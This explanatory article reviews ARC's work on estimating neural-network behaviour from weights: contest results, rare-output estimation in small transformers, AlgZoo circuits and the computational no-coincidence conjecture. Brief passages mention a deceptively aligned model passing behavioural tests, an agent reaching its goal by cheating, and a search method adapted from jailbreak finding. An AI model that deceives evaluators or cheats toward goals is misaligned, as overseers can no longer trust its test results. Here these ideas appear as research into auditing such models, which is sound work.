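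In the warm-up, the leading entries seemed to be variants of ARC's K = 3 method, combined with trained networks that took the cumulant estimates as inputs. ARC then made the networks four times deeper for Phase 1 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling instead (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

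The most successful published designs choose their inputs carefully. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and a sampler has to cover only the input's possible directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses the same set of directions for every network. The set comes from coding theory and is spread evenly enough to give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five. This entry's score was about a quarter of the Monte Carlo reference score.

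Other contestants built on the idea. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed the contestants' public write-ups with help from a language model. The table compares some of the entries.

| Phase 1 entry | Approach | Public score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo reference | Random sampling | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread directions | 1.55 |
| kaileh57 | The same, skipping neurons that are rarely active | 0.97 |
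| Team Puffi | The same, with a correction calculated from the weights | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | Modified cumulant propagation | 16.5 |

Team Puffi's better entry is partly mechanistic, though most of its accuracy came from sampling. It calculates what the averages should be at the ninth layer, compares them with the averages from its samples, and uses the difference to correct the final estimate. This correction reduced the error by 17.6 per cent in the team's tests, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.8 to 26.3 per cent.

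The team's mechanistic entry still improved considerably on ARC's method. It starts from K = 3 and replaces the huge fourth-order table with a summary of at most four patterns, an idea borrowed from cosmology. On 30 new networks with 32 layers, it had 77 per cent less error than ARC's K = 3 method and 48 per cent less than K = 4, while using about a two-hundredth of the computation of K = 4. Its error also grew more slowly with depth. But it was about eight times worse than sampling with evenly spread directions, and it isn't purely deductive, because the team fitted some of its coefficients to 160 example networks.

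Fixed sampling may have little room left to improve. According to jamesrahenry's census, the contestant kaileh57 proved that, for an idealised network of infinite width, no other fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with positive weights could beat the one in use by more than about 0.02 per cent. Further gains would have to come from calculations that need less compute or from methods that use the particular network's weights, so mechanistic ideas could still help, at least in combination with sampling.

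The public scores also warrant some caution. Two entries with far lower scores than any in the table disappeared from the leaderboard when AIcrowd rescored Phase 1, and nobody has published how they worked. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out another entry that used the same number of operations on every private network but different numbers on the public ones. AIcrowd replied that it ran every entry on 50 public and 50 private networks, partly to catch such differences.

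For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. If the conjectured formula holds, this change reduces the K = 3 error by a factor of about 500. One early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged two estimates, giving covariance propagation 75 per cent of the weight and sampling 25 per cent. It reported an error score about 25 per cent below its baseline while using less than a tenth of the budget. Submissions closed on 17 October. According to a contestant's forum post, the winners were to be announced on 15 November, but neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published final rankings by early December.

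A win for a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would confirm that the approach is practical for wide networks, where ARC's theorem already supports it. It would not reverse the Phase 1 result for networks that are deep relative to their width, where the best known methods still rely mainly on running the network. ARC's expectation, however, was about the best possible algorithm, which may not have been found yet.

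## Does it work on trained networks?

So far the approach works only on very small networks. The largest trained network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. On small language models, the method closest to ARC's approach estimated the probability of rare outputs better than random sampling did, but worse than methods that search for inputs that trigger those outputs.

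### What training changes

In wide random networks, cumulant propagation can leave out most high-order cumulants because complicated patterns mostly cancel. Training adjusts the weights so that useful patterns don't cancel, and some of these patterns may involve many neurons.

Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1 equally often, and one of them is always the product of the other two. Any two are independent, so every covariance between them is zero. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent and give a 1/8 chance that they are all −1. The true probability is zero, because the product of two −1s is +1.

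The third-order cumulant reveals this connection. But if one neuron is the product of 19 others, no cumulant below the twentieth order reveals it. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10²⁹ groups of 20, so an estimator can't check them all. Such a connection is very unlikely in a random network, but training could produce one if the connection reduced the error. The estimator would then be inaccurate unless an explanation identified the 20 neurons.

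### Rare outputs of small transformers

ARC's first test on transformers came before it adopted sampling as its benchmark. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used three models with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Given a string of tokens (words or parts of words), each model scores 48,262 possible next tokens and outputs the one with the highest score. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token, such as "tree", on random inputs.

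Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal strings, English words, Spanish words and Python code ending in a colon. They drew every token independently, apart from a few fixed parts, so most inputs were nonsense. They ran each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find the true frequencies, then chose up to 256 target tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use about 65,500 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

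Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare output more common and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target only when the input ends in a token with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there. A program can draw that token half the time instead and count each success as two millionths. The average is still one in a million, but a handful of runs is enough to find it.

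The program discovers which inputs to favour by calculating how each token affects the target's score. One version, ITGIS, adjusts the chances of each token separately. The other, MHIS, changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together. Wu and Hilton adapted MHIS from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards.

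The other two methods extrapolate from the network's internal values and don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one, GLD, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and calculates the chance that the gap closes.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) is closer to ARC's ideas. The last step of each model turns a list of 512 numbers into the token scores. QLD collects this list for many random inputs and splits each list into two uncorrelated parts. The first lies along a single direction that is especially important for the target, and the second contains everything else. QLD presumes that the parts are independent, so it can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial lists. The estimate is the fraction of these lists that would produce the target,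 which QLD computes with a sorting trick instead of checking each list.

QLD works best when both parts contribute equally to the rare output. In an idealised case with bell curves, it can then detect a one-in-a-billion event in about 32,000 runs instead of a billion. If only one part matters, it has no advantage over ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

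p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The score is 0 for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives average scores over the eight kinds of input, and lower is better. The first row shows the score for the best single guess used for all tokens, and ordinary sampling does about as well here.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
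| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (bell curve) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (independent parts) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (search, tokens separate) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (search, tokens together) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of method beat the constant guess, and importance sampling beat extrapolation at every size. QLD's lead over the constant guess shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four. Many more runs improved QLD, but it levelled off while still worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption is the cause. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend closely on each other, as with the three neurons above.

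The comparison is somewhat unfair to QLD, which uses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 target tokens. The searches need new runs for each token, or about 17 million in total. But QLD is only loosely related to heuristic explanations. It assumes that the values in its sample are typical, which ARC's later rule for mechanistic estimators does not allow, and it ignores how the earlier layers produce those values.

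The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. The searches often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so they returned an estimate of zero, which makes the score infinite. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that nobody would have those answers in real use. They repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite at zero, and added a new method that also works with the network's final internal values.

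The new method breaks a rare event into stages. If a tenth of cases pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on through nine thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a billion, though no single stage is rare. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more, QLD did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating might be the safer error in an audit for catastrophic risks.

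So searching for inputs is not clearly the best approach even on these models. But Parulekar and Liu also assumed a simple distribution for the internal values, and its tails fit poorly, which caused some severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings. The measured frequencies are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. And all these tests concern single tokens, which a developer could block, while the behaviour that worries safety researchers would usually take a long series of outputs.

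### One trained layer

By October 2025 ARC had moved on to theoretical work on simpler networks, mostly with random weights (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*). Hilton said the methods ARC hoped to develop would use a network's intermediate layers much more than QLD does. The AIcrowd page for the White-Box Estimation Challenge calls methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard", so the contest starts with networks that have random weights.

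ARC did take one step towards training in 2025. It studied networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and only the second is trained. Before a final activation function, such a network computes

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + … + vₙφ(wₙ·x),

where x is a list of independent normal inputs, φ is the activation function, the w's are the random weights and the v's are the trained ones. Training can choose the v's so that the simple parts of the neurons' outputs cancel and a complicated part remains. ARC therefore doesn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work, because the largest cumulants in the hidden layer may not be the low-order ones.

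Instead, ARC approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and works out the distribution of f from the polynomial's coefficients. The simplest interesting case is a sum of terms Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, where A is a symmetric grid of coefficients. The variance of f is then

2 Σ AᵢⱼAᵢⱼ,

and its third-order cumulant is

8 Σ AᵢⱼAⱼₖAₖᵢ.

Each sum runs over all values of the indices. An estimator can calculate both from the grid alone, without running the network. With enough of these cumulants, it can estimate the network's average output.

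Higher-degree polynomials need larger tables of coefficients, called tensors. With 100 inputs, the degree-3 tensor has a million entries and the degree-4 tensor has 100 million. These tensors are the explanation π. If the hidden layer is wide enough for the accuracy required, all the tensors that matter fit within the length allowed by the matching sampling principle. ARC also believes that a program could learn them while the network trains. This may be the clearest example so far of an explanation that a machine could use without a person needing to read it.

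The remaining problem was how to calculate each cumulant of f, which is in general an infinite sum. Its terms join copies of the tensors in different ways, much as the formula above joins three copies of A in a loop. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. If the layer is merely large, the estimator needs a faster way to calculate the terms and identify which ones it can ignore. ARC reported substantial progress on this in 2025 but does not appear to have published a solution since.

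Even a full solution would cover little of ordinary training, which changes every layer. ARC calls the setting "ultimately a fairly narrow" one. It also expects the algorithm to be complicated, so the algorithm could be slower than sampling in practice, although it might do better on typical networks than the theory guarantees.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also taken the opposite approach, training every weight but keeping the networks tiny. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

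These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. A network with d neurons updates their values h after reading a number x by the rule

new h = ReLU(W h + u x),

where W is a d × d grid of weights and u is a list of d weights. After the last number, another grid of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the network chooses the position with the highest score. For a list of n numbers, this makes d² + d + nd parameters. As before, the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

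| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC found that a network can locate it perfectly with weights of only +1 and −1. After the network reads x₀ and then x₁, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, the scores for the two positions are 2 and −2, and the network correctly outputs the first position.

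The trained 10-parameter network comes very close to this. The possible pairs (x₀, x₁) form a plane, which the ReLUs divide into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, it is enough to check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger to show that the network is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. There a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line that is very slightly tilted. The pairs between the two lines are the ones it gets wrong. They make up about

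1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

of all pairs, very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas a sampler would need tens of thousands of runs to match it.

ARC also scored this explanation by surprise accounting. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them added 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in four wedges added 4 bits, and finding them nearly equal in the other two added about 11 bits per wedge. Almost no surprise remained, so the total was about 40 bits. ARC did not independently measure how much selection training applied to the network, but it thinks 40 bits is a plausible match and so counts the network as fully understood.

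Checking every region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure. It also used the analysis to build a better network by hand, with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far. When the network reads x, their values a and b change approximately as follows:

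new a = a + b, new b = ReLU(x − a − b).

Suppose the list begins 1, 3, 2. The pair (a, b) starts at (0, 0) and becomes (0, 1), then (1, 2), then (3, 0). The sum a + b is the largest number so far (or zero, if all the numbers so far are negative), and b is how much the latest number raised that sum.

Three more neurons use these two. One compares the latest number with the largest so far. The other two do the same, but each leaves out one particular earlier number. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but the trained network has only 16 neurons.

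Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched them to anything in its hand-built version. Even the descriptions of the first five are approximate, and the errors are more significant for the more complex neurons. ARC considers this account incomplete because it doesn't give a good estimate of the 95.3 per cent accuracy. An interpretability researcher might still be satisfied with it, since it identifies real parts of the mechanism and led to a better network.

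Sampling is hard to beat on this network. One run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so a laptop can do 10,000 runs in well under a second and estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match this with a mechanistic estimate. To rule out a lucky guess, it suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimate's squared error over many altered versions of the network. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgoZoo models a major breakthrough.

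The difficulty may come from recurrence as well as training. A recurrent network reuses its weights at every step, so patterns can build up in it even when the weights are random. In 2025 ARC expected random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, and had no method for them. The 432-parameter network is both recurrent and trained, so it combines two unsolved problems.

### Attempts since January

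Several readers attempted the challenge online. One found that a simple formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, closely predicts the values of four neurons. Another described how the final state encodes the position of the answer. But these accounts relied partly on patterns observed in the network's behaviour, whereas a mechanistic estimate requires deducing those patterns from the weights.

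A contestant in the White-Box Estimation Challenge reported calculating the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly matching the figure from sampling. The code is private, so this is not yet a published solution. The exact match is also odd, because even a million random runs would typically give an accuracy off by about 0.0002. A correct calculation should therefore differ slightly from the sampled figure. An exact match would be expected if the method had sorted the errors in a sample into categories and added them up again, but that would not explain how often the errors occur.

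Christiano wrote later in 2026 that ARC could not yet succeed even for the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC had succeeded on the 10-parameter network, but researchers explained that one by hand, and ARC wants an automatic method that scales to much larger models. No result published by early December 2026 appears to have changed this situation.

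## Does everything a network does have an explanation?

Nobody has explained the 432-parameter AlgZoo network, but ARC assumes an explanation exists. This assumption rests on the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023).

### Reasons and luck

Like ARC, Gowers uses the example of π. Mathematicians expect all ten digits to be equally common in π, although in 2023 nobody could even rule out that all the digits after some point are 0s and 1s. Gowers argues that if π favoured some digits, there would have to be a reason, and almost any reason he can imagine would show its effect within the first million digits. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits without finding a pattern.

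The first step is the no-coincidence principle: any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. For example, e^(π√163) looks like an arbitrary combination of constants, but it equals

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

A random number would be this close to a whole number only once or twice in a trillion tries. This number is so close because it is the sum of a series that begins 640,320³ + 744, and all the later terms are extremely small.

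Ordinary luck needs no explanation. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime. About 7 per cent of numbers of that size are prime, so this was only slightly lucky. Gowers also limits the principle to sufficiently natural statements, which excludes claims built from arbitrary numbers.

ARC's claim is broader. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bets that all computational phenomena have good explanations, however messy the computation. For example, someone might expect a search algorithm to solve 1 per cent of a class of random puzzles and find that it solves 99 per cent. Christiano notes that people have eventually explained essentially every such surprise in mathematics and physics. Physicists have no name for this principle, but they act on it by having graduate students work on an unexplained result until it makes sense. Christiano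 sees a trained network as the same kind of object on a much larger scale, so he thinks its behaviour very likely has an explanation, though he puts the chance that finding one is practical below 50 per cent.

ARC also expects the explanation to be short. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, recalls that the team went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a heuristic argument that seemed about as simple as the statement. The Hadamard conjecture was a worrying exception. It says that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC found no simple argument for it. Matolcsi concluded that ARC was more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone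 has missed a simple explanation.

### The coincidences that nobody explained

This record is less impressive if mathematicians mostly notice the coincidences they can explain. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (DeDeo, 2024) bases this objection on the theory of proof length. Under a widely believed assumption, many true statements have only extremely long proofs. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, failed for some thousand-digit number. In principle, we could prove this by subtracting each smaller prime in turn and showing that the result is never prime. But no computer could ever finish writing the proof, and it would not tell us why the conjecture failed.

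DeDeo suggests that the no-coincidence principle may be a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A mathematician who trusts it will not consider a claim that, if true, would be a coincidence with no reason behind it, and so will never learn that the claim is true. One who does look for a proof will eventually give up, perhaps feeling that someone more able would have found it.

Some mathematicians reject the principle. In *Opinion 90*, Zeilberger (2008) compares it to a religious belief and argues that many elegant facts are true "Just Because". One example is that the digits 1828 appear twice in a row in e = 2.718281828…

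ARC would not ask for a reason in a case like this. Hilton explains that the test is whether a coincidence is too unlikely given how many others someone could have picked. There are about 1,000 possibilities that take 10 bits to specify, and if each has a 1 per cent chance, about ten will happen by luck. ARC expects a reason only when a statement that takes n bits to specify had a chance far below 1/2ⁿ. The chance of four digits repeating at a given place is 1 in 10,000. But with a hundred well-known constants and ten places to look in each, the chance of finding a repeat somewhere is about 10 per cent, and people would notice many other patterns too. Surprise accounting uses the same kind of calculation.

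DeDeo's objection is harder to answer in this way, because some of the truths without short proofs might also be very surprising. ARC replies that a reason does not have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this, although the only proof ARC knew of assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. A statement can also be hard to prove without being a coincidence. A long random list of logical conditions will almost certainly contradict itself, so nobody should be surprised when it does, even if the shortest proof of the contradiction is enormous. DeDeo's argument therefore shows only that the record of mathematics could be misleading.

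### A precise version for circuits

In 2023, ARC formulated a precise conjecture that mathematicians could in principle settle. Neyman (2025) published it in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1. Every gate acts on three wires in a way that can be undone, so different inputs to the circuit always give different outputs. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. It picks each gate at random from the 40,320 possible gates of this kind, and also picks the gate's three wires at random.

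The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. Take n = 20, so that the circuit has 60 wires. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random function, each of them has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we expect about a million such cases. The chance that there are none at all is about

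e^(−2ⁿ) = e^(−1,048,576) ≈ 10^(−455,000).

There are fewer than 10^(70,000) ways to build the circuit, so we would not expect even one of them to have the property by luck. Yet some do have it. A circuit that simply flips every wire turns the final zeros into ones. ARC's conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure of this sort, and that a short text can describe it. More exactly, there is a program V, the verifier, that reads a circuit and a piece of advice π and then accepts or rejects, such that:

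- the running time of V and the length of π are at most some fixed power of the circuit's size;
- for every circuit that has the property, some π makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

V may therefore accept some circuits that lack the property, and ARC thinks this is unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The property then depends on chance for only one input in 2ⁿ, and a circuit like this has it about 37 per cent of the time. V has to accept those circuits, but the untouched wires may be the only structure that π can point to. If so, V will also accept the other 63 per cent, which lack the property. This is why ARC regards π as a heuristic argument and not a proof.

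### Why this form, and what could refute it

ARC arrived at this version after several others failed. It first considered graphs with far more triangles than a random graph would have, but the principle was true there for an uninteresting reason. It then considered circuits with a single output that is always 1. Many kinds of random circuit give the same output for nearly every input, so there was no coincidence to explain. V could also have succeeded without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC prevented this shortcut by requiring instead that a circuit with n outputs never return all zeros, since a few random runs would rarely find such an output. But ordinary random circuits still did not behave like random functions, so ARC switched to random reversible circuits, which do as far as anyone knows.

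The 99 per cent figure matters because the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if V could never accept a circuit wrongly. NP = coNP is the claim that whenever the answer "no" to a type of question always has short evidence that is quick to check, the answer "yes" does too. Here, one input that breaks the property is enough to show that a circuit lacks it, but showing that a circuit has the property is much harder. ARC believes that NP = coNP is false, as most complexity theorists do. With the 99 per cent figure, V only has to detect that a circuit is not random in some way that might produce the property. For example, it could count the types of gate and flag any circuit with unusual proportions.

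The conjecture would be very hard to disprove. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, so a disproof would also prove that NP ≠ coNP. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a forum post, points out that this would prove P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous unproven statement in computer science. Nobody could disprove the conjecture by describing a family of circuits and proving both that they have the property and that no short advice shows this, because the proof could itself serve as the advice. ARC suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove the conjecture even if it is true, because they can't rule out the tiny chance that some circuit has the property by luck.

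There is little direct evidence. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC reports that it sampled small reversible circuits with the property and that all of them had very obvious structure, but it doesn't know whether this holds for larger circuits. It also says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The *Amplifying* post leans the same way. It shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99 per cent could be raised as close to 100 as we like, though the resources needed would rise steeply, and few people believe that a perfect verifier exists.

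The conjecture could also be true without helping ARC much, if V accepted the right circuits by some trick, without π describing any structure. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true in this unsatisfying way than to be false in an unsatisfying way. But ARC would take a real refutation seriously. In the Alignment Forum version of the post, it calls its belief in the conjecture at least partly "load-bearing" for its whole agenda. If the conjecture were false, ARC might stop believing that networks are explainable and change direction.

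### The same question for networks

Reversible circuits are not much like neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* which random networks behave like random functions. This matters because if a network gives similar outputs for most inputs, it is no coincidence when all of its outputs have something in common.

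They considered very wide networks whose random weights keep the values at about the same size from layer to layer. Suppose two inputs produce values with correlation k at some layer, where the correlation is over the random choice of weights. At the next layer the correlation is

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / (a₀² + a₁² + 2a₂² + 6a₃² + …).

The a's are the coefficients of the activation function's expansion in Hermite polynomials, which ARC also uses in cumulant propagation. The first, a₀, is the function's average when its input follows a standard bell curve.

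If a₀ is zero, two uncorrelated inputs remain uncorrelated. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation between any two inputs then shrinks exponentially with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other or the activation function is a straight line. If a₀ is not zero, some correlation always remains. For ReLU, a₀ is about 0.399, and even unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU makes a₀ zero. We can apply the formula repeatedly to two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5:

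| Layers passed | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.399 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In a deep ReLU network, all inputs end up looking alike, while in the shifted version they end up almost unrelated. GELU has the same problem as ReLU, but tanh doesn't, because its average is already zero. Tanh or a shifted function is therefore the natural choice for a no-coincidence conjecture, although ARC has mostly worked with plain ReLU.

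The result requires an extremely wide network. The formula leaves out corrections that are inversely proportional to the width but may grow with depth, so the width may have to increase exponentially with the number of layers. The proof also relies on an approximation that ignores even smaller corrections. The remaining dependence between outputs is much larger than in random reversible circuits, where it is exponentially small.

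Dunbar and Aaronson then restated ARC's conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. In their version, the coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, however, this property does not appear to be rare. Each input has a 1/2ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37 per cent of random networks would have none, and the verifier could not accept all of these and still reject 99 per cent of random networks, as it must. A small change would probably fix this. If the property involved only half of the outputs, a typical network would have about 2^(n/2) such inputs, and having none would again be an outrageous coincidence.

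As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved, refuted or revised either conjecture, although AI systems settled many other open problems that year.

### "Obama" follows "Barack"

Both conjectures concern purely mathematical objects, but a language model has also learned facts about the world. Matolcsi argued in 2025 that such facts were the most likely reason ARC's project might fail. His example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which continues "Barack" with "Obama". It does so because of an election and the history behind it, which are not inside the network. An explanation of GPT-2 can only take as given that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", which Matolcsi called an empirical regularity.

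It is hard to decide what else an explanation should take as given. Suppose a model behaves nicely in every test in which someone asks it to. That is a regular pattern too, and if an explanation can assume it, we learn no more from the explanation than from the tests, and a deceptively aligned model would pass. But an explanation that assumes too little may be very hard to find. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them, but finding it would mean rediscovering physics that the model never learned, possibly with far more computation than it took to train the model.

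At that time ARC expected to take some logical facts as given, for example that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. Christiano dropped this idea in a reply to Matolcsi in 2026. ARC now holds that an explanation must account for everything surprising in a purely computational system and may assume only facts about data from an unknown source. The rules of chess and the two programs playing fully determine how much losing its queen lowers one program's chances against the other. An estimator should therefore be able to deduce this figure more accurately than it could by playing out a series of games. The explanation would describe the structure that the program has learned, without listing every such figure, and the estimator would work out finer details as it ran for longer.

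As before, the estimator may learn from samples what people ask a model, but not how often the model answers correctly. It has to deduce that from the weights.

Good behaviour might be disguised as a fact about the data. Christiano admits that the inputs might come from a process that draws them at random and discards any on which the model would misbehave. But a description of this process would have to contain the model, so it would be about as complicated as the model. By contrast, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes only a tiny part of the model's parameters to represent. ARC wants to assume the simplest facts from which it can derive the model's performance, so it would not need a strict line between what to explain and what to assume.

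Sometimes no simpler facts explain a network's behaviour, as when it has memorised a random table. Christiano expects dangerous models to be different, because misalignment requires internal machinery for planning, memory and inference, and the behaviour of such machinery is a computational fact. This is plausible for planning, but a reader commenting on ARC's conjecture suggested that most of a language model's accuracy comes from a vast store of knowledge, and much less from reasoning. In that case, most of the explanation would be a second copy of that knowledge, and only a small fraction of it might matter for safety.

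### Learning the real world from samples

To use this approach on a real model, ARC needs a description of the inputs the model will receive. One option is to have a second network generate them from random numbers, which makes the whole problem mathematical. Matolcsi objected that this only moves the difficulty to the generator, which has learned from real data and whose behaviour would need explaining too.

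Christiano proposes to learn the facts about the data much as a model does. A program would adjust a flexible description of the environment until it predicted the data well. The description would predict various intermediate quantities rather than every word or pixel. The original model learned whatever helped to reduce its training error. Christiano argues that if the description contains everything about the environment needed to predict that error, it should contain at least everything the model could have learned. The program would still have to choose which facts to work on.

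This leaves one part of the method dependent on ordinary machine learning. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano acknowledges that the learned description has to generalise well, even though the analysis of the model does not rely on generalising from samples. If the description comes from training data and the world changes, the estimator could analyse the model perfectly and still give the wrong risk. For instance, the description may rule out a phrase that later occurs, and the estimator would then give no weight to how the model responds to it.

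ARC has not tested any of this. Christiano thinks ARC could do so fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, but it is still stuck on that step. He also says the new position makes the agenda look much more ambitious. Its advantage is that failure would be easier to recognise, because ARC could no longer excuse one on a purely computational network by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity.

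Tools and people also complicate explanations. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web, the explanation depends on what the web contains. ARC's earlier answer was that the explanation only needs as much information about these things as the model has. Matolcsi found this confusing, because it seemed to explain why the model expects to succeed rather than why it does succeed. Christiano replies that ARC wants to explain the actual success, and would learn facts such as "the calculator gives correct results" in the same way as other facts about the environment.

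That may be enough for a calculator, but it is less clear how to handle people, who have no weights to analyse and may change their behaviour in response to the model. In daily life we explain what people do by their goals. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are competent and it is their job to fill the shelves, not because he knows where the food comes from. An explanation of a model that works with people will probably need steps like this. But if it relies on them too heavily, it could amount only to the claim that a competent agent was pursuing its assigned goal, which would be equally true of an agent that reached the goal by cheating.

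The same problem arises when a model builds another AI system and leaves the work to it. Christiano agrees that the first model would be as uncertain as people are about whether the new system was aligned, and says that ARC's method would not guarantee the new system's alignment. ARC would offer its techniques to AI systems that do AI research, just as it does to human researchers.

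## Could the explanation of a large model be found at an affordable cost?

A short explanation can exist but be impossible to find in practice. Suppose a program expands a secret key of 256 binary digits into a billion digits that look random. The program and the key fit on a few pages and explain every digit. But if the program is well designed, no one knows how to find the key from the digits alone without trying around 10⁷⁷ keys. The no-coincidence principle could therefore be true even if an auditor who receives a finished network has no practical way to explain it.

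### Hiding how a program works

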